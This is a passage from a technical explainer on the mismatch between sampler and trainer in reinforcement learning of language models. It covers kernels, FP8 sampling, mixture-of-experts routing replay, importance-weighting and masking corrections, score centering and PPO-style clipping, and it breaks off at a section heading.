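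All four models that Ke and colleagues trained collapsed without changes, but none collapsed with the RoPE change alone. For Qwen3-1.7B, that change had lowered the starting KL by only 3.4%, so an engineer judging fixes by the starting KL would probably have rejected it. The RoPE change increased training computation time by 0.9–2.0%, and changing all three parts increased it by 5.3–10.9%.

Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some parts of the model distort the updates more than others. They found that values in those parts are spread unevenly between neighboring BF16 numbers, while values in most other parts are spread almost evenly. Uneven spacing could bias rounding errors in one direction, which would fit Dong and colleagues' finding that biased token weights, but not random noise, widened the gap. But uneven spacing can't be the whole explanation, because it was greatest in the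 normalization step, yet RoPE was enough on its own. All the models were Qwen-based and trained on math, so the important rounding points may be elsewhere in other models.

### Kernels and batch size

A kernel is a GPU program for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Its results can depend on the batch size because it has to keep thousands of cores busy. A large batch has enough tokens for each group of cores to compute complete sums. With a small batch, this would leave many cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum into parts, gives them to different groups and adds the partial results, which changes the order of addition.

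The sampler's batch shrinks as responses finish, so a token's probability can depend on which other responses are still running. Some kernels also add partial results in the order they arrive, which can change the total even when the input is identical. Zhu and colleagues found that the difference between two runs of one engine with the same settings was 95–97% as large as the difference between the sampler and trainer. An engineer should therefore check how much each engine's results vary between identical runs before attributing a mismatch to differences between the engines.

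Batch-invariant kernels split every sum the same way regardless of batch size, so batch size no longer causes numerical differences. Differences remain when the engines divide the model among different numbers of processors. With batch-invariant kernels, changing that number from four to two still produced 98% of the usual difference.

### Engines that match bit for bit

An exact match requires the same operations, rounding and order of addition throughout the forward pass. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* achieved this between vLLM and TorchTitan, a PyTorch training library, by checking every kernel in the forward pass, importing vLLM's merged operations into the trainer and adding matching gradient calculations. On Qwen3-1.7B, the KL was exactly zero, and the model reached a higher reward within 100 steps than it did with mismatched kernels. The matched run was 2.4 times slower.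 It also used separate copies of the model code for training and inference, so a small edit to either could break the match.

VeXact is the sampler used in the training comparison described earlier. According to *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, it avoids the problem of separate copies by using the same Hugging Face model code as the trainer, and both engines use its batch-invariant kernels. It never splits the attention calculation for one token among groups of cores, because splitting would change the order of addition. To regain some speed, it processes long prompts in chunks and spreads the model's layers across processors.

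Fixed kernels are still slow. Zhu and colleagues found that VeXact's forward operations ran at no more than 36% of normal speed on Qwen3-30B-A3B. For a whole training run, they put the worst-case throughput loss from a fixed order of addition at 91%, partly because such systems don't support every way of dividing the work. They report that teams mainly use these engines to debug failing runs.

A short debugging run doesn't need to be fast, so it can use slower kernels that bring the KL to exactly zero. If the run still fails, engine mismatch is not the cause. If it recovers, the engineer can restore the faster kernels one at a time to see which one brings the problem back. Starting from zero also avoids overlap between the sources of mismatch.

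Zhu and colleagues' own system, UniMatch, makes the order of addition irrelevant rather than enforcing one order. Where possible, it has each processor compute complete sums, which it then only has to collect. Elsewhere, it converts partial results to integers on a shared scale before adding them. Integer addition is exact, so 256, 1 and 1 add up to 258 in any order. Each engine can then keep its own batch sizes and number of processors.

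With UniMatch, a training step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with the unmodified engines on two models with 30 to 35 billion parameters. In a 300-step comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, training kept improving with UniMatch, while the AIME 2024 score of the model trained with the unmodified engines peaked near step 220, then fell from 34.3% to 2.2%.

An exact match may therefore no longer require a large loss of speed. But UniMatch has about 43,000 lines of code, written for one generation of Nvidia processors. It matches the probabilities exactly, but not every gradient calculation.

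At every level of token entropy in these experiments, the median mismatch between the engines was 65–96% of the median change in log-probability from one optimizer step. Such small errors matter because an importance ratio that includes both can contain almost as much numerical error as change from the policy update.

### Quantized sampling

Many teams sample in FP8, an 8-bit format that, compared with BF16, halves the memory for weights and doubles the theoretical speed of an H100 processor. The more precise of its two common versions has three fraction bits, so the next number above 1 is 1.125, a step 16 times larger than BF16's. To fit values into FP8's narrow range, the engine divides each block of numbers by a scale based on the block's largest value.

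If the trainer uses BF16, only the sampler rounds values to FP8. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* describes how several teams traced the resulting error on Qwen3-4B. They first suspected the FP8 multiplication kernels. To test this, they rounded values to FP8, converted them back to BF16 and multiplied them with an ordinary BF16 kernel. The results were almost the same as with real FP8 kernels, and both differed from plain BF16 about 100 times more than they differed from each other. The error therefore came from the rounding, so a better kernel would not have removed it.

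The same method can test a whole run without FP8 training software. The teams kept BF16 training but rounded the trainer's weights and intermediate values to FP8 in the forward pass. Far fewer importance weights then reached their cap, which indicates that the trainer agreed more closely with the FP8 sampler. Adding the same rounding to the backward pass changed little.

Unified FP8, which uses FP8 for both training and sampling, had a similar effect. It also narrowed the log-probability gap on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. With BF16 training and FP8 sampling, the gap grew with model size, up to a trillion parameters. This evidence covers agreement between the engines but doesn't include a run that collapsed with mixed precision and survived with unified FP8.

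In practice, FP8 training saves less than one would expect from the smaller number format. The trainer keeps an extra copy of the quantized weights and some high-precision intermediate values. With small batches, such as four responses, converting between formats can make FP8 training slower than BF16. Results also changed between versions of Nvidia's FP8 library.

In these experiments, the "KL loss" at step 1 was higher with unified FP8 than with mixed precision, even though the trainer and sampler agreed better. This metric is probably the KL between the trainer and a reference model, which would rise if the reference model ran in higher precision than the FP8 trainer. An engineer who mistook it for sampler-trainer KL would have rejected unified FP8.

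### How a tiny difference changes the chosen experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router scores each expert, keeps the few with the highest scores and mixes their outputs. Suppose a router chooses two of three experts, and the two engines' scores differ by only 0.001.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler's scores | 2.000 | 1.000 | 1.001 | 1 and 3 |
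| Trainer's scores | 2.000 | 1.001 | 1.000 | 1 and 2 |

The router weights each chosen expert in proportion to the exponential of its score, so the second choice contributes 27% of the layer's output. A difference of 0.001 has therefore caused a different expert to produce that 27%.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often the two engines chose different experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated responses to 2,048 math problems with SGLang and rescored them with Megatron. About 10% of routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two engines was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model.

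Routing isn't the only reason mixture-of-experts models have a larger gap. Yu and colleagues found that even where both engines chose the same experts in every layer of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, the differences between their raw scores had a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.08 for a dense model and 0.34 where the routing differed. Routing on earlier tokens may account for some of this, since for almost every token the engines had chosen different experts somewhere in the preceding text.

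### Routing replay

Routing replay makes the trainer use recorded experts instead of choosing its own. There are two versions:

- Recompute replay (R2) records the experts that the trainer chooses when it computes π_old, and reuses them during the updates.
- Rollout replay (R3) records the experts that the sampler chooses, and reuses them both when computing π_old and during the updates.

R2 addresses routing changes caused by staleness but not those caused by engine mismatch, and it has no effect when there is only one update per batch. R3 addresses both causes.

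In R3, the trainer takes only the list of experts from the sampler and still computes the mixing weights from its own scores:

weight of expert i = exp(trainer's score for i) / sum of exp(trainer's scores) over the sampler's chosen experts

In the example, the trainer would use experts 1 and 3 with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Because these weights depend on the trainer's scores, the router still receives gradients.

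R3 lowered the KL on Qwen3-30B-A3B from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the dense model's value, and made tokens with large probability ratios about ten times rarer. Steps took only about 3.5% longer, and each machine needed only a few extra gigabytes of ordinary memory.

Ma and colleagues then trained two versions of the model on about 100,000 math problems for up to 180 steps. The table gives the best average score on four benchmarks for runs with one update per batch. If a run collapsed, the step at which it did is in parentheses.

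| Method | Fine-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.23 (60) | 61.69 (105) |
| GRPO with capped token ratios | 66.24 (105) | 69.22 |
| GRPO with R3 | 71.83 | 70.73 |
| GRPO with R3 and capped ratios | 70.14 | 69.17 |

With eight updates per batch, plain GRPO collapsed at step 120 after reaching 48.84, while GRPO with R3 reached 68.05 without collapsing. R3 also prevented a collapse on software engineering tasks, raising the SWE-bench Verified score from 31.8% to 38.6%. It prevented another on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a model from a different family.

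The evidence that R3 prevented these collapses is stronger than the evidence that it improves learning. Each reported score is the best in its run, and a run that fails at step 60 has had less time to improve. On the base model, R3 scored only 1.5 points higher than capped ratios. The runs with one update per batch used a learning rate of 3e-6, three times the rate in the runs with eight updates per batch, which may have made them more likely to fail.

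### How replay changes the policy

Replay trains a slightly different model from the one that developers will use. During training, the experts for each token are fixed, but after training, the router chooses freely. In the example, an update might raise expert 2's score well above expert 3's. The ordinary model would switch to expert 2, but under replay the trainer keeps using expert 3 for that response. Zheng and colleagues point out that both versions of replay bias the target policy in this way. R2 doesn't change the policy at the first update on a batch, because the trainer would choose the recorded experts anyway, but R3 can. The recorded choices also become outdated as the weights change, which *PR2* (2026) tries to correct by predicting how the router will change.

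Zheng and colleagues suspect that this bias is why R3 did not help in their on-policy runs. Their use of 8-bit sampling with 16-bit training may be the more important reason. R3 corrects the choice of experts but not the error from 8-bit rounding, so a large mismatch would have remained. A run with R3 and the same precision in both engines would help separate the two explanations.

Even with R3, part of the gap between the engines can come from the trainer alone. When Zhu and colleagues ran the trainer twice over the same responses with replayed experts, the two passes differed by 53% of the usual gap. The trainer and sampler differed by 56% of the usual gap, so further changes to the sampler could have removed very little of the remaining difference.

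## Reweighting or discarding tokens on which the policies disagree

When an engineer can't remove the gap between the engines, the trainer can correct for it in the loss. Most corrections weight each token's gradient by the ratio used in the KL estimate. Weighting by the exact ratio gives the correct gradient on average but can have very high variance, so practical methods cap large weights or drop tokens, which introduces some bias.

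Three invented tokens show how these rules differ. Some rules use π_old and others use π_θ, but the two are equal before the first update, so the example needs only one trainer probability, π, and one ratio, r = π/μ.

| Token | μ | π | r | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| Confident outlier | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.24 | 3.2 |
| Unlikely outlier | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 4.6 |

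The engines disagree strongly about both outliers, but only the unlikely token has a large ratio. A token that the sampler gives a probability of 0.8 can't have a ratio above 1.25.

### Rules for single tokens

The table gives the weight each rule assigns to each of the three tokens. The first five rules use the thresholds from Yu and colleagues' comparison. DPPO and DRPO, which depend on the sign of the advantage A, use a limit of 0.15.

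| Rule | Weight | Ordinary | Confident outlier | Unlikely outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ratio | r | 1.02 | 1.24 | 100 |
| Truncated importance sampling | min(r, 2) | 1.02 | 1.24 | 2 |
| IcePop | r if 0.5 ≤ r ≤ 5, otherwise 0 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 0 |
| KPop | r if the binary KL is at most 2, otherwise 0 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 100 |
| Calibrated importance sampling | min(r, 1 + 2.3 × (1 − π)) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 3.28 |
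| DPPO, A > 0 | r, or 0 if \|π − μ\| > 0.15 and r > 1 | 1.02 | 0 | 100 |
| DPPO, A < 0 | r, or 0 if \|π − μ\| > 0.15 and r < 1 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 100 |
| DRPO, A > 0 | r × (1 − (π − μ)/0.15) | 0.95 | −0.33 | 93 |
| DRPO, A < 0 | r × (1 + (π − μ)/0.15) | 1.09 | 2.80 | 107 |

Truncated importance sampling (TIS), proposed by Yao, Liu and colleagues, caps the ratio. The sampler picks the unlikely outlier once in 10,000 draws, so at a ratio of 100 this token adds 0.0001 × 100² = 1 to the average squared ratio, about as much as the rest of the vocabulary combined. With the ratio capped at 2, it adds only 0.0004. The cap introduces bias, because the token now contributes 2% of what it should. TIS never removes a token's contribution entirely, and it leaves ratios below 1 unchanged.

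IcePop, from Zhao, Liu and colleagues, drops tokens whose ratio falls outside an interval. This removes the unlikely outlier, and also tokens whose probability the sampler greatly overestimates, such as token A from earlier, with a ratio of 0.025. Dropping token A barely changes the update because its weight was already close to zero. Most of the bias comes from dropping improbable tokens whose probability the sampler underestimates.

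Guo and colleagues, who helped develop IcePop, found that the result was very sensitive to the interval. With limits of 0.4 and 5, the gap between the engines grew sharply. They describe this as shrinking the interval, but it is wider than the 0.5 to 5 in the table, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a wider or narrower interval works better.

They replaced the interval with KPop, which treats the vocabulary as two events, the sampled token and everything else:

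binary KL(π‖μ) = π × log(π/μ) + (1 − π) × log((1 − π)/(1 − μ))

KPop drops a token if this value, or the same formula with π and μ swapped, exceeds a threshold. The larger of the two values is 0.43 for the confident outlier and 0.036 for the unlikely one, so a threshold low enough to remove the unlikely outlier would also remove the confident one. KPop keeps more of the improbable tokens than IcePop does, which reduces bias, but it also keeps a token with a weight of 100.

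Calibrated importance sampling caps the difference in log-odds instead of the ratio. By the identity described earlier, this is the same as capping the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − π), so the cap tightens as the trainer's probability π rises. At λ = 2.3, it is looser than a fixed cap of 2 when π is below 0.565 and tighter when π is above it. The cap removes almost all of the confident outlier's excess weight, but this hardly changes the gradient, because the gradient on a token's raw score is proportional to 1 − π, which is 0.01 here.

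Yu and colleagues estimated bias and variance on a base model. The bias in the gradient was 0.0064 with calibrated importance sampling and 0.0078 with TIS. The calibrated method added 0.0081 to the variance, while the exact ratio added 0.0132.

The method also needs a floor on 1 − π. When π is very close to 1, the cap comes so close to 1 that it acts on rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities. Yu and colleagues set the floor at 0.005. Without it, average accuracy on one model fell from 34.8% to 29.0%, which was worse than with no correction.

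### Limiting the shift in probability

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that probability ratios are the wrong quantity to limit. PPO clips an increase in a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, which moves very little probability, but may allow a decrease from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves much more. Their method, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), replaces the clip with a limit on |π − μ|, the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. It drops a token only if this change exceeds the limit and the update would increase it further.

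This is the same as PPO with a clip width of 0.15/μ. The width is 0.19 for the confident outlier and 1,500 for the unlikely one. DPPO therefore drops probable tokens that have moved too far and usually keeps rare ones, which may be important for exploration. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that tokens with a sampling probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of those sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, so a rule that handles them badly affects a sizable part of the batch.

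DRPO (divergence regularized policy optimization), a successor to DPPO by the same authors, replaces the on-off mask with a smooth penalty. As a token's probability moves further from its value under μ, the gradient shrinks, reaches zero at the limit and then reverses, pulling the probability back. When the update already points back toward μ, the penalty strengthens it. With a positive advantage, the confident outlier gets a weight of −0.33, so the trainer lowers its probability even though the response was good.

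Only the factor in parentheses in DRPO's weight is bounded, although Yao, Zhou and colleagues describe the weights themselves as bounded. The full weight also includes r, so the unlikely outlier still counts about 100 times. DPPO and DRPO limit how far the policy moves, but not the variance from rare tokens.

DRPO matched or beat the best accuracy of the other methods in all six settings tested, which covered four models and several precisions. GRPO often collapsed in the 8-bit settings. An objective that used the token ratio without a limit did well in some settings but lost accuracy in three. On Qwen3-4B-Base, its accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17. Applying the DRPO penalty only outside DPPO's limit worked about as well as applying it everywhere, so most of the benefit seems to come from pulling back tokens that have passed the limit.

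The strength of the penalty in these runs is unclear. The listed "regularization threshold" is 12.5, but a probability can't change by more than 1, so a limit of 12.5 on that change could never reverse a gradient. The figure may instead be the coefficient 1/(2δ), which would make the limit δ equal to 0.04.

DPPO also uses only the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update would widen the gap between the policies. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) changes this test to match the divergence the mask is meant to control.

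### Rules for whole responses

Token weights don't correct for drift in the preceding text. Response-level rules use the product of the token ratios, K = r_1 × r_2 × … × r_T, to reweight or discard the whole response. For example, suppose each of the three tokens appears in a separate 1,000-token response whose other 999 ratios multiply to 1.

| Rule | Weight on every token | Ordinary | Confident outlier | Unlikely outlier |
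|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence truncation | min(K, 2) | 1.02 | 1.24 | 2 |
| Sequence masking | K if 0.5 ≤ K ≤ 2, otherwise 0 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 0 |
| Geometric-mean masking | Keep if K^(1/T) is between 0.999 and 1.001 | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Drop if A < 0 and the mean of log(μ/π) exceeds δ | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Sequence masking removes the large products that cause most of the variance, but one bad token can make it discard the other 999. The geometric mean is less sensitive to a single token, especially in long responses. It is 1.0046 for the response with the unlikely outlier, well outside the illustrative limits in the table, so the mask drops that response. If the response had 10,000 tokens, the mean would be 1.0005 and the mask would keep the response.

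The two masks also favor different lengths. Under the earlier assumption of independent, normally distributed log-ratios with a KL of 0.0002 per token, they would keep the following shares of responses:

| Tokens | Sequence masking | Geometric-mean masking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.9% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 17% | Nearly 100% |

Sequence masking discards most long responses, while masking by the geometric mean discards most short ones because fewer errors cancel in a short response. If length is related to difficulty, either mask changes which problems the model learns from.

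*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a one-sided mask that drops a response only if its advantage is negative and its mean log(μ/π_θ) exceeds a chosen threshold δ. This mean is the response's average k1, or equivalently the negative log of the geometric mean of π_θ/μ. Because μ is the probability returned by the inference engine, the measure includes both engine mismatch and staleness.

DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. All three example responses pass, because the trainer gives each outlier a higher probability than the sampler did, which makes the mean negative. The rule therefore does not stop a ratio of 100 in an incorrect response, which PPO's clip also lets through. It does mask responses full of tokens like token A. PPO already removes the gradient from those tokens when the advantage is negative,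 so the mask's added effect is to remove it from the rest of the response. According to the report, the mask improved stability in some otherwise unstable runs, but the report gives no figures.

Dropping only responses with negative advantages also shifts the average advantage. In the earlier group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, so the advantages sum to zero. Dropping one wrong response raises the sum to +0.58. A positive average strengthens the drift toward the sampler that Marek and Ryabinin describe, so this kind of mask could add some bias.

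### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin remove that drift without using a ratio. For each sampled token, score centering subtracts the average gradient that the sampler's choices would produce at that position:

centered gradient = A × ( ∇ log π_θ(sampled token) − sum over all tokens v of μ(v) × ∇ log π_θ(v) )

In the earlier "yes" and "no" example, the gradients for the raw score of "yes" were 0.2 and −0.8, and they averaged 0.1 because the sampler picks "yes" 90% of the time. Subtracting this average gives 0.1 and −0.9. If both answers earn a reward of 1, the expected update is now 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, as it should be.

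If only "yes" earns a reward, the expected update is 0.09. The trainer's true gradient is 0.16, so score centering gives a biased estimate of it. But 0.09 is exactly the gradient for the sampler's policy, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.9.

Every token still contributes to the update, and the variance stays low because nothing multiplies the gradient by a large number. The push on a sampled token's raw score becomes A × (1 − μ), which can't exceed the size of the advantage. For the ordinary token, the confident outlier and the unlikely outlier, the pushes are 0.50, 0.20 and almost 1 times the advantage, compared with 0.50, 0.012 and 99 times with the exact ratio.

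The sum covers the whole vocabulary, which is too much to store for every token. Marek and Ryabinin therefore record only the probabilities of the sampler's 128 most likely tokens and fill in the rest from the trainer's distribution, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. This performed as well as the full calculation in every setting they tested, and run times stayed within 1% of usual.

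They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on math problems with an increasingly coarse sampler. Responses were at most 1,024 tokens long.

| Sampler | No correction | TIS | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit floating-point cache | Collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers with a 4-bit integer cache | Below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The percentages are training accuracy. With the milder 8-bit sampler mentioned earlier, the run without correction was stable and reached 58%, so there was little to gain from correction. TIS and score centering were run three to five times each in the settings shown, while most of the other methods were run once.

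Score centering works less well with stale data because it still measures how reward depends on the sampler's choices, which may be far from the trainer's after many updates. In runs that updated the sampler only every 64 steps, combining score centering with TIS or an IcePop-style mask gave the best results. To combine them, the trainer weights the gradients first, then subtracts the average of the weighted gradients.

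### Sampler replay

*Sampler Replay* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026) treats the sampler as the model to improve, since users get the inference engine's version. The inference engine can't compute gradients, so the method uses the trainer to approximate them. The aim is to make the trainer's gradient suit the sampler, rather than adapting the sampled data for the trainer.

During generation, the inference engine records the intermediate values that pass between the model's layers, called hidden states, and the raw scores at the end. In the training pass, the trainer replaces its own values with the recorded ones:

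replayed value = trainer's value + stop-gradient( sampler's value − trainer's value )

The result equals the sampler's value, but the gradient flows through the trainer's computation as if nothing had been replaced. Routing replay applies a similar principle to the choice of experts.

Aghajohari and colleagues prove that replaying only the final raw scores gives the same gradient as score centering over the full vocabulary. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the raw scores is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others, minus each token's probability under the model. Replay changes those probabilities from π to μ. Score centering subtracts the average difference, μ − π, which also replaces π with μ. This is why the centered update in the "yes" and "no" example matched the sampler's gradient.

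Replaying the hidden states also addresses differences in the lower layers, which can exist even when two engines produce the same final probabilities. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B with a fixed disturbance to the sampler's weights, the sampler's true gradient could be computed. In the first layer, the cosine similarity between this gradient and the trainer's (1 means the same direction) was 0.76 with full replay, 0.49 with only the raw scores replayed, and 0.43 with score centering.

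Full replay can still fail when the two models are far apart. The researchers therefore add a weight based on the hidden states:

weight = max( 0, 1 − d/τ )

where d is the largest cosine distance between the engines' hidden states at any layer, and τ is the distance at which the trainer drops the token. They call this activation trust weighting. It silences tokens for which the trainer's computation is a poor guide to the sampler's, whatever their probabilities.

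After 600 steps of training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with a heavily compressed sampler, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 55.9% of the validation puzzles using replay and trust weighting, compared with 45.6% using score centering. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the two methods reached the same final performance, but score centering reached it sooner. Replay without trust weighting collapsed on that model. When the sampler was up to 63 updates behind, replay and score centering both failed unless the trainer also reduced the weight of mismatched tokens.

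Adding TIS to score centering usually slowed learning in the compressed-sampler runs on the larger models, and stopped it altogether on the 30-billion-parameter model. One likely reason is that TIS reweights the data toward the trainer's policy while score centering aims at the sampler's.

Trust weighting has no firm theoretical basis, and τ ranged from 0.0001 to 0.3 across the experiments, so it may need tuning in a new setting. The method also requires storing hidden states, which can take up 370 gigabytes for a batch of 256 Sokoban responses at the limit of 8,192 tokens. The team loaded these states while the processors worked on other data, which kept training as fast as with score centering.

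An alternative is to add the sampler-trainer KL to the loss as a penalty, which Aghajohari and colleagues tried using the k3 estimator. When combined with score centering, the penalty helped slightly with an 8-bit sampler, but the run collapsed when they perturbed the sampler's weights. Without score centering, the penalty did not prevent collapse in any of their settings.

### Comparisons among the corrections

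*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* makes the most direct comparison with an ideal run. In GRPO runs on Qwen3-1.7B, it compares corrections by how closely their reward followed that of the run with VeXact, the bit-identical sampler. Rejecting responses by engine mismatch, π_old/μ, gave a higher reward than rejecting them by π_θ/μ, which also includes the policy changes that PPO's clip already limits. When token ratios were capped at 2 and responses were also rejected, the reward closely followed that of the VeXact run. The choice between k1 and k3 for rejection made little difference.

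The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the cap, because no run used truncation without rejection. The denominator in PPO's ratio also differed: runs with rejection alone used the sampler's probabilities, while the combined runs recomputed π_old. The rejection limit is also hard to reuse. As printed, the rule sums the KL over a response and rejects the response if the total exceeds 0.001. At a KL of 0.0002 per token, the total would reach that limit after five tokens, so the code may average over tokens instead.

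Yu and colleagues compared more methods on three mixture-of-experts models. They trained each for 87 steps on grade-school math problems, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens, and repeated every run with three seeds. The table gives the average accuracy on five math benchmarks. The last column shows how much data each rule capped or dropped on the first model.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Capped or dropped |
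|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 | None |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 | 0.06% of tokens |
| TIS | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 | 0.8% of tokens |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 | 3.6% of tokens |
| KPop | 33.5 | 36.2 | 69.1 | 1.3% of tokens |
| Sequence truncation | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 | 14% of responses |
| Sequence masking | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 | 95% of responses |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 | 3.8% of tokens |

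Calibrated importance sampling scored highest on all three models, but its lead was small. On the first model it was 0.6 points ahead of IcePop, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.55 across seeds. At every other positive value of λ tested, the calibrated method scored between 32.5 and 34.1, slightly below IcePop.

When Yu and colleagues lowered the TIS cap from 2 to 1.13, the cap affected 4.3% of tokens, close to the calibrated method's share, but average accuracy fell to 8.9%, far below the untrained model's 28.9%. A fixed cap that tight mostly reduces the weight of improbable tokens, so the result fits the finding by Dong and colleagues that a sustained bias on such tokens damages training. Accuracy was even lower, at 6.0%, with a version of the calibrated method that also raised small weights to at least (1 + π)/2. For token A, this would raise the weight from 0.025 to about 0.5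 and restore most of the oversampling that the ratio was meant to cancel.

### Why the results differ

Most corrections only delayed the collapse in the Qwen3-4B-Base runs of Zhang and colleagues. These results differ from the good results above because the studies tested different things. Yu and colleagues stopped their runs after 87 steps, when even the uncorrected ones had not collapsed, so their scores show how well a correction helps a working run learn. The uncorrected Qwen3-4B-Base run failed at around step 300, and its responses were several times as long. Errors that a token-level rule leaves in the preceding text have more room to build up in longer responses.

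One would also expect a partial correction to delay collapse. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, TIS slowed the growth of the gap but did not stop it. If the remaining bias accumulates at every step, the correction can appear to prevent collapse over 100 steps even though training collapses within 1,000. Marek and Ryabinin saw this when they disturbed the sampler's weights. Training with TIS was stable at the smallest disturbance, but it collapsed at around step 180 at the next level and step 40 at the largest.

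How well a correction works also depends on the source of the mismatch. PPO's ordinary clip worked in their test with stale data but failed with a compressed sampler. DPPO collapsed under the disturbed weights, although Qi, Zhou and colleagues found it more stable than GRPO in ordinary training. A team choosing a correction should therefore rely more on tests that resemble its own run in response length, number of steps and type of mismatch than on the overall ranking.

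### How a masked run can look healthy

In the study by Yu and colleagues, sequence masking produced small gradients because it removed 95% of the responses, and the trained model scored about the same as with no correction. The gradient norm was typically 0.15 and never went much above 0.6, while with the exact ratio it peaked at about 70. Judged by gradient norm alone, sequence masking would have looked like the most stable run.

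Most of those responses probably had products that were too small rather than too large. Sequence truncation, which acts only on products above 2, affected 14% of responses. If the products were distributed similarly in both runs, about 81% of responses had a product below 0.5. Truncation gives these responses less than half their normal weight but does not count them as affected, so the 14% figure understates how much data is down-weighted.

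IcePop can drop fewer tokens even as the gap between the engines widens, as Guo and colleagues observed, so a falling mask rate is not reassuring. Outliers can also be larger in corrected runs. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the largest |log r| in a batch stayed near 10 without corrections but reached between 16 and 38 with them, as the models grew more confident. Replay hides the gap completely if the trainer computes the KL from the replayed scores, because these match the sampler's by construction. Measuring the real gap then requires a separate pass without replay.

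Engineers using any of these rules should compute the divergence before applying the rule and log the share of tokens and responses it drops. Splitting that share by response length and by the sign of the advantage shows whether the rule is removing a particular kind of data. The effective sample size, computed from the final weights with zeros for dropped responses, shows how much of the batch is left. If only 5% of 1,024 responses remain, the model learns from about 50, and the compute used to generate the other 970 or so doesn't contribute to the update.

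## Keeping updates small: stale data, clipping and learning rate

Corrections in the loss address a gap between the sampling and update policies that already exists. Engineers can also slow the gap's growth by limiting how far the weights move before new responses are sampled. This directly reduces staleness, and the earlier comparison of learning rates suggests that it also limits engine mismatch.

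### From a KL limit to clipping

Limits on policy change are older than the reinforcement learning of language models. In 2015, Schulman, Levine and colleagues introduced TRPO (trust region policy optimization), in which each update solves

maximize the average of (π_θ/π_old) × A, subject to average KL(π_old‖π_θ) ≤ δ

The objective predicts the gain in reward accurately only while π_θ stays close to π_old, so the constraint keeps them close. For a small change d in the weights, the KL is about ½ × F × d², where F measures how strongly the weights affect the probabilities. With many weights, F is a matrix. TRPO uses this approximation to choose a step, then checks the KL and shortens the step if the KL exceeds δ.

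Suppose a policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, and training can change only the raw score for "yes". Then F is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With δ = 0.01, the score can move by up to √(0.02/0.16) ≈ 0.35, which would raise the probability to about 0.85. At a probability of 0.99, F is only 0.0099, so the score can move by up to 1.42. TRPO therefore takes smaller steps where the probabilities are more sensitive to the weights, while a fixed learning rate does not adjust for this sensitivity.

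TRPO requires extra passes through the model at every update. PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids these passes by clipping token ratios. Clipping removes a token's own gradient once its ratio has moved too far, but the gradients of other tokens change the same weights and can push the ratio further, so clipping does not enforce a limit. It also has no effect on the first update from a batch.

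Many PPO programs therefore add early stopping. They estimate KL(π_old‖π_θ) during the updates on a batch and skip the remaining updates if the estimate passes a limit. In Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching code, the limit is 1.5 times a target that defaults to 0.01, or 0.015. If one update produces a KL of 0.0001 and later updates point in the same direction, the KL grows with the square of the number of updates and passes 0.015 at the 13th. If the directions are unrelated, the KL grows in proportion to the number of updates and takes about 150 to reach the limit.

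GRPO and its relatives keep PPO's clip but rarely enforce a KL limit. Early stopping is also less useful in language-model training, where a batch often feeds only a few updates, and it has no effect when there is only one. Skipping updates also wastes responses that took a long time to generate. If early stopping is used, it is better to measure KL from π_old than from μ, because engine mismatch could otherwise exceed the target before the first update. In most runs, a small learning rate, often around 1e-6, provides much of the limit on policy change that TRPO's constraint once provided.

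Clipping doesn't always prevent collapse. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Li, Elmahdy et al., 2026) describes a PPO run that trained Qwen2.5-7B to use a search tool over several turns. At steps 243 and 247, the ratios on formatting tokens varied widely. After step 250, the model increasingly broke the required output format, the share of valid tool calls collapsed and the gradient norm exploded. The learned baseline's estimates also became erratic, so stale data may not have been the only cause.

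### How data becomes stale

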